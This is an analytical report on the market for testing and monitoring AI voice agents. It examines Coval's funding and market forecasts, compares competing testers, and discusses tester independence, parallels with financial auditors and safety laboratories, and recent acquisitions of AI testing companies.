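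Speech Technology's *Cash Flows in to Speech Company Coffers* gives the sizes of some of the rounds: $500 million for ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices; $315 million for Runway; and $200 million for Synthesia. Decagon, which makes customer service agents, raised another $250 million in January. These four rounds come to about $1.27 billion, less than a fifth of the total, and Runway and Synthesia work mainly in video.

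Coval expects the voice recognition market to reach more than $20 billion by 2031, while Norwest writes that the global voice recognition market has already passed $22 billion this year. These figures contradict each other if they describe the same market.

Norwest's figure matches a January 2026 forecast, Mordor Intelligence's *Voice recognition market growing at 22.38% CAGR to 2031* (2026), which puts the market at $22.49 billion in 2026 and $61.71 billion in 2031. Most of that market is unrelated to AI agents that answer a clinic's phone. It includes chips, microphone arrays and software for smartphones, smart speakers, cars and watches, and Mordor lists Apple and Samsung among the leading companies.

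Coval's figure is harder to trace. The closest match in amount and year is MarketsandMarkets' *AI Voice Generator Market worth $20.71 billion by 2031*, published in December 2025. It covers software that produces speech, whose largest customers are media companies that need dubbing, narration and voices for game characters. Coval may instead have combined Mordor's $22 billion figure for 2026 with the forecast's end date of 2031, but neither forecast is about voice agents.

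Some forecasts cover voice agents alone. MarketPublishers' *AI Voice Agents Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* (2026) estimates sales of $2.54 billion in 2025 and $35.24 billion in 2033. MarketsandMarkets' *Voice Agents Market 2032* (2026) estimates $2.32 billion in 2025 and $27.45 billion in 2032. The table compares the estimates for the same two years, using each forecaster's own growth rate to calculate missing figures.

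| Market | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recognition, higher estimate | $22.5bn | $61.7bn |
| Voice recognition, lower estimate | $11.5bn | $27.5bn |
| AI voice generators | $5.4bn | $20.7bn |
| Voice agents, two estimates | $3.3bn to $3.5bn | $18bn to $19bn |

Norwest's figure is therefore between six and seven times the size of the market Coval's customers work in. Coval's figure is close to the forecasts for voice agents, though it is for a different market. None of these forecasts deserves much weight. The lower estimate for voice recognition comes from MarketsandMarkets' *Speech and Voice Recognition Industry worth $23.11 billion by 2030*, which values the market at $9.66 billion in 2025, while Mordor values it at $18.39 billion. Neither firm's forecast for 2031 can be precise when their values for 2025 differ by almost a factor of two.

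### The $80 billion saving

Norwest also cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that conversational AI will save contact centres $80 billion in 2026, but omits the forecast's date. Gartner (2022) published it on 31 August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figure covers lower labour costs from voice and chat together, before subtracting the cost of the software.

Gartner expected AI to automate one in ten customer conversations by 2026, up from 1.6% when it made the forecast, and put the world's contact centre workforce at about 17 million. If the whole saving of about $80 billion came from automating that tenth, it would equal about $47,000 for each of the 1.7 million workers replaced. That is high for an industry with many workers in India and the Philippines. But Gartner also expected savings from partial automation, such as software that takes a caller's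 name and policy number before a person answers.

Gartner's later surveys show slower change. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20% had cut staff because of AI. Another 55% were serving more customers with about the same number of staff, which also saves money. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In April, Gartner (2026) found that 31% of service leaders had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. None of these surveys measured total savings, so the $80 billion figure is still a four-year-old forecast.

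### How much companies might spend on testing

Norwest interviewed large companies before investing and reports that they asked which company would dominate this category of software, not whether it should exist. Experts it spoke to expect the number of voice agents in large companies to grow three- to fivefold in the next few years, with monitoring and evaluation taking "a meaningful share of total spend at scale". Norwest doesn't give the share or say how many companies it interviewed.

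The words "at scale" are the doubtful part. MarketsandMarkets estimates that running a voice agent costs $0.07 to $0.15 a minute, less than the $0.25 a minute Cekura charges for a test call. Suppose a clinic takes 200 three-minute calls a day at $0.10 a minute, or $1,800 a month. One full release test of 630 calls, at about $470, would add about 26% to that month's bill. A bank with 20,000 calls a day of the same length and price would spend $180,000 a month, and the same test would add about 0.26%.

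The bank will have more kinds of requests to test, and perhaps dozens of agents, so its real share would be higher. But spending on simulation depends on how many agents a company has and how often it changes them. Only monitoring grows with the number of calls, and a company can limit that cost by scoring a sample of them. The investment case is therefore strongest for companies with many different agents, which are the customers Norwest has in mind.

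If testing made up 5% of spending on voice agents, the testing market would be about $170 million this year and $900 million in 2031. That could support a few companies of Coval's size, even without the larger figures.

### What else a buyer could choose

Coval has at least four close competitors, which also test agents before launch and monitor them afterwards. They differ mostly in where the tests come from.

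Cekura generates test cases from a description of the agent. This is quick, but the tests will probably omit any request that the description leaves out. Roark relies more on real calls. Its software drafts a repair from a failed call and replays the repaired agent against that same call, according to Voice AI Space's *Roark*. The Next Web reported in June that Roark had replayed more than 10 million minutes. Evalion writes its test sets with specialists in the customer's field and adds human review, according to Voice AI Space's *Evalion*.

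Hamming, which started testing voice agents in August 2024, has moved towards security. Its investor Y Combinator still lists it as a quality-testing platform in *Hamming AI*, but Hamming now also sells simulated attackers. An attacker might ring a bank's agent and try to talk it into reading out a stranger's balance, which an ordinary test with well-meaning callers wouldn't include.

| Company | Main source of tests | Customers it names | Latest funding found |
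|---|---|---|---|
| Coval | Written scenarios and personas | Large companies | $28m, June 2026 |
| Hamming | Simulated callers and attackers | Banks, hospitals | $3.8m, December 2024 |
| Cekura | The agent's description | Healthcare, finance, retail | $2.4m, July 2025 |
| Roark | Replayed and simulated calls | Voice and chat AI teams | No reliable figure |
| Evalion | Specialists in the field | Large companies | No reliable figure |

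Hamming raised $3.8 million in seed funding (*Hamming.ai Announces $3.8 Million Seed Led by Mischief*), and Cekura raised $2.4 million (Kabra, 2025, *Cekura has raised $2.4M to help make conversational agents reliable*). Coval's $28 million round was more than seven times the size of Hamming's, but Coval did not come first in the only published comparison of the companies' judges, which Evalion employees helped write.

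Larger companies are also entering from neighbouring fields. Modulate, previously known for moderating voice chat in video games, raised $25 million in September (Dina, 2026, *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls*). Its software combines more than 100 small audio models, and one of its new uses is checking whether voice agents work as intended. TestMu AI, which tested ordinary software under the name LambdaTest, launched a product in August that generates test scenarios from an agent's code (TestMu AI, 2026).

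Many buyers already get some testing from the platform they use to build the agent. Retell AI scores a sample of its customers' calls on latency, misheard words, invented facts, wrong tool calls and whether the agent solved the problem. A clinic with one agent on Retell gets these scores without sending its recordings to another company.

Retell's word error rate can miss errors because the process that makes the reference transcript uses the original transcript as well as the recording. If the recogniser wrongly transcribes a mumbled word as "fifty", the second process may keep "fifty" in the reference, and the error won't be counted. Retell acknowledges that the reference can contain errors but expects it to be much more accurate than the original.

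General tools for evaluating language models, such as the open-source Promptfoo, are another option. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) lists data leaks and unsafe tool calls among the risks Promptfoo addresses. Such tools suit the part of the agent that reads and writes text, but not its speech recognition or timing.

A company can also build its own tests. Roark's *Launch HN* argues against this, because the company would have to store call data, build a replay system, define its criteria and keep all of it up to date. Roark sells the alternative, but its list of the work involved is fair. An in-house team, however, can check the company's booking system after each call without giving an outsider access to it. In-house tests may be enough for a clinic with 20 scenarios and a programmer.

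### Who owns, pays, chooses and sees

A tester is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the result can influence it. They could do so by owning the tester, paying it, choosing the criteria or controlling who sees the results. A tester may be independent in some of these respects but not others.

Twilio owns part of Coval through its investment arm. Besides telephone infrastructure, Twilio sells Conversation Relay, a service for building voice agents. If a clinic's agent is slow, the cause may be Twilio's network or the clinic's own software, and Twilio would prefer that tests attribute the delay to the software. Because another firm led the funding round, Twilio is unlikely to control Coval, and even less likely to alter a latency score. But it might discourage Coval from publishing a comparison of telephone suppliers. Coval did not disclose in its release the size of Twilio's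 stake or whether it came with board rights.

Twilio also has an interest in honest tests, because it sells more when customers trust their agents. Andy O'Dower, its field chief technology officer, gives trust as the reason for the investment.

The Next Web suggests that Twilio wants testing kept separate, since it invested in Coval when it could have built its own tool. But Twilio already has its own version of part of Coval's product. Twilio's *Voice Insights Conversation Relay Insights Dashboard* documents monitoring of live calls for latency, interruptions, silences and errors, though it doesn't describe simulated callers, which Coval also offers.

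Like the figures from Pipecat and LiveKit, the latency on Twilio's dashboard leaves out part of the caller's wait, in Twilio's case the delay between its network and the caller. An outside measurement such as Coval's is useful because a buyer can compare it with Twilio's figure to see how much delay Twilio omits.

Y Combinator has invested in the testing companies Coval, Hamming and Cekura, and Speech Technology lists it among the investors in Bland, which sells voice agents. When Cekura ranked nine live agents, the one on Bland's platform came first. A reader choosing a platform would want to know about the shared investor, though it isn't evidence that the ranking is wrong. Hamming describes itself as independent of every agent platform and model supplier, but it lists among its individual backers two employees of OpenAI and one of xAI, both of which sell voice models. These backers' stakes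 are probably small.

Deepgram is a customer and partner of Coval, and the release does not list it as an investor. It sells speech recognition, which is one of the things Coval measures. In the release, its chief operating officer, Anoop Dawar, cites Coval's testing as reassurance about Deepgram's own product, saying that thanks to the partnership companies "can rest assured it's working properly".

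The partnership could matter most for word error rate, because Coval's reference transcript also comes from a speech recogniser. Suppose two agents each mishear 40 words in 1,000. If one uses the same recogniser as the reference, its measured error rate would be near zero, because both transcripts would contain almost the same mistakes. If the other uses a rival's recogniser that makes half of those mistakes, its measured rate would be 4%, even though the two agents are equally accurate. A buyer comparing recognisers should ask which one Coval uses for the reference, or supply transcripts that people have checked.

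The agent's owner usually pays for the testing, and also chooses the scenarios, writes the questions for the automatic judge and sets the pass mark. The owner can replace a failed call with a repeat and share only the favourable reports. Retell's tool has a similar feature, "Calibrate to Success", which marks a failed measure as passed for a particular call. Such controls have honest uses, since automatic judges often make mistakes.

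None of this is a problem while the owner is looking for faults to fix, because a clinic that makes its own tests too easy mostly misleads itself. It becomes a problem when the results go to someone else, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy the agent or a regulator investigating a complaint. A 95% pass rate means little to them unless they know who picked the scenarios, how many calls the agent made and how often the owner repeated the test.

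The hospital can easily remedy this by ordering its own test, with scenarios that the seller has not seen, since Coval needs only a telephone number to test an agent. The software, the shareholders and the judge would be the same, but the hospital, which has the most to lose from a bad agent, would control the payment, the criteria and the results.

### What auditors and safety laboratories do differently

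Financial auditors also take money from the companies they examine. In the United States, independent directors on a listed company's board choose its auditor and approve the fee. The auditor must follow published standards and may not invest in its client or keep the client's books. The company has to publish the auditor's opinion, and a public regulator inspects the audit firms. Congress tightened these rules in 2002, after Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit.

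A manufacturer likewise pays a safety laboratory such as UL Solutions to test a toaster. The laboratory tests it against a published standard, which the manufacturer cannot rewrite after a bad result. Inspectors later make unannounced visits to the factory to check that the toasters still match the sample the laboratory tested.

It is normal for the tested company to pay, and the safeguards are the published standard and the compulsory report. Coval's customers have no equivalent of either. For most uses they don't need one, just as a company doesn't need an auditor's opinion on its internal sales forecast. But a Coval result is closer to a manufacturer's own workshop test than to a safety certificate, even though an outside company's software produces it.

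A certificate for a voice agent would also be harder to keep valid than one for a toaster, whose design stays the same until the manufacturer changes it, because a supplier can replace the agent's language model overnight. Hamming argues that every change to the prompt, the model or the call routing makes a new agent that needs a new test. Hamming sells tests and so benefits from this advice, but the advice is correct. The narrowest duties would be the easiest to certify, such as disclosing that the agent is an AI or checking a caller's identity before reading out a balance.

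The rule against keeping a client's books is directly relevant to Coval's plans. Coval already helps Phonely retrain its agents, and Norwest describes a longer-term product, "Voice OS", that would cover monitoring, compliance, fine-tuning (further training of a model) and inference (running it). Coval would then be testing models that it had trained and was running. Customers may find that convenient, but it would weaken the argument for an outside tester even if no one acquired Coval.

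### Will platforms absorb the testers?

Larger companies bought at least three makers of AI testing tools in 2026, for different reasons. In March OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating and running AI workers. This is the clearest case of a supplier buying a company that tests its products. A team could now be using a tool that OpenAI owns to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's.

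The case matters because the tool is widely used. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo report more than 350,000 users to date and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. They also promise that Promptfoo will remain open source, so outsiders can check the code for bias and keep their own copy if they dislike a change, which they could not do with a closed product such as Coval's. OpenAI will still decide which features its own engineers build next.

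In August Dynatrace agreed to pay about $915 million for Arize, whose platform evaluates language model applications during development and in service. *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) reports that Dynatrace expects the market for monitoring AI to exceed $10 billion by 2030. The deal ends Arize's independence as a company, but Dynatrace sells monitoring software, not the models that Arize evaluates. The price shows Coval's investors that a testing company can be worth a great deal, though Arize serves AI applications of every kind.

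Dina (2026) reported in *No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500* that Beacon bought Haize Labs in September. Beacon plans to apply Haize's work, which includes attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, to 45 software companies. This deal followed another pattern, since it makes Haize something like an in-house tester for a large group of companies.

None of the three companies specialised in telephone calls, so they are only indirect evidence about Coval's market. The evidence that voice testing will stay separate is mostly recent funding and new companies. Cekura raised its seed round in 2025, Evalion started the same year, and Coval and Modulate raised larger sums in 2026. But investors in young companies usually get their money back through a sale or a stock market listing, so a company that raises money may still be taken over.

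Norwest expects evaluation to follow cloud infrastructure, where products that began as tools grew into platforms. If it does, Coval would add other functions before any company acquired it. Norwest reasons that whoever owns the testing layer early tends to own the relationship with the engineers who build on it. Twilio or a model supplier could want to buy a testing company for the same reason.

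The most likely outcome is that platforms and independent testers will do different kinds of testing. Platforms already hold the recordings and logs of the agents they run, so they can score live calls cheaply, and Retell and Twilio already do. But platforms have less reason to help customers find out that a competitor's agent is better. A bank with agents from three suppliers will need to test all three with the same simulated callers, and a hospital that wants proof before it buys an agent will not accept the seller's own scores. Those customers have the best reason to pay for a separate tester.

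Coval's customers should also prepare for a change of owner. A company that keeps its own copies of its scenarios, judge questions, human labels and recordings could take them to another tester, or use them to test in-house, if one of its suppliers bought Coval. The scores would be harder to move, because a new tester's judge would make different mistakes. The company would need to run both testers on the same calls for a while before comparing new scores with old ones.
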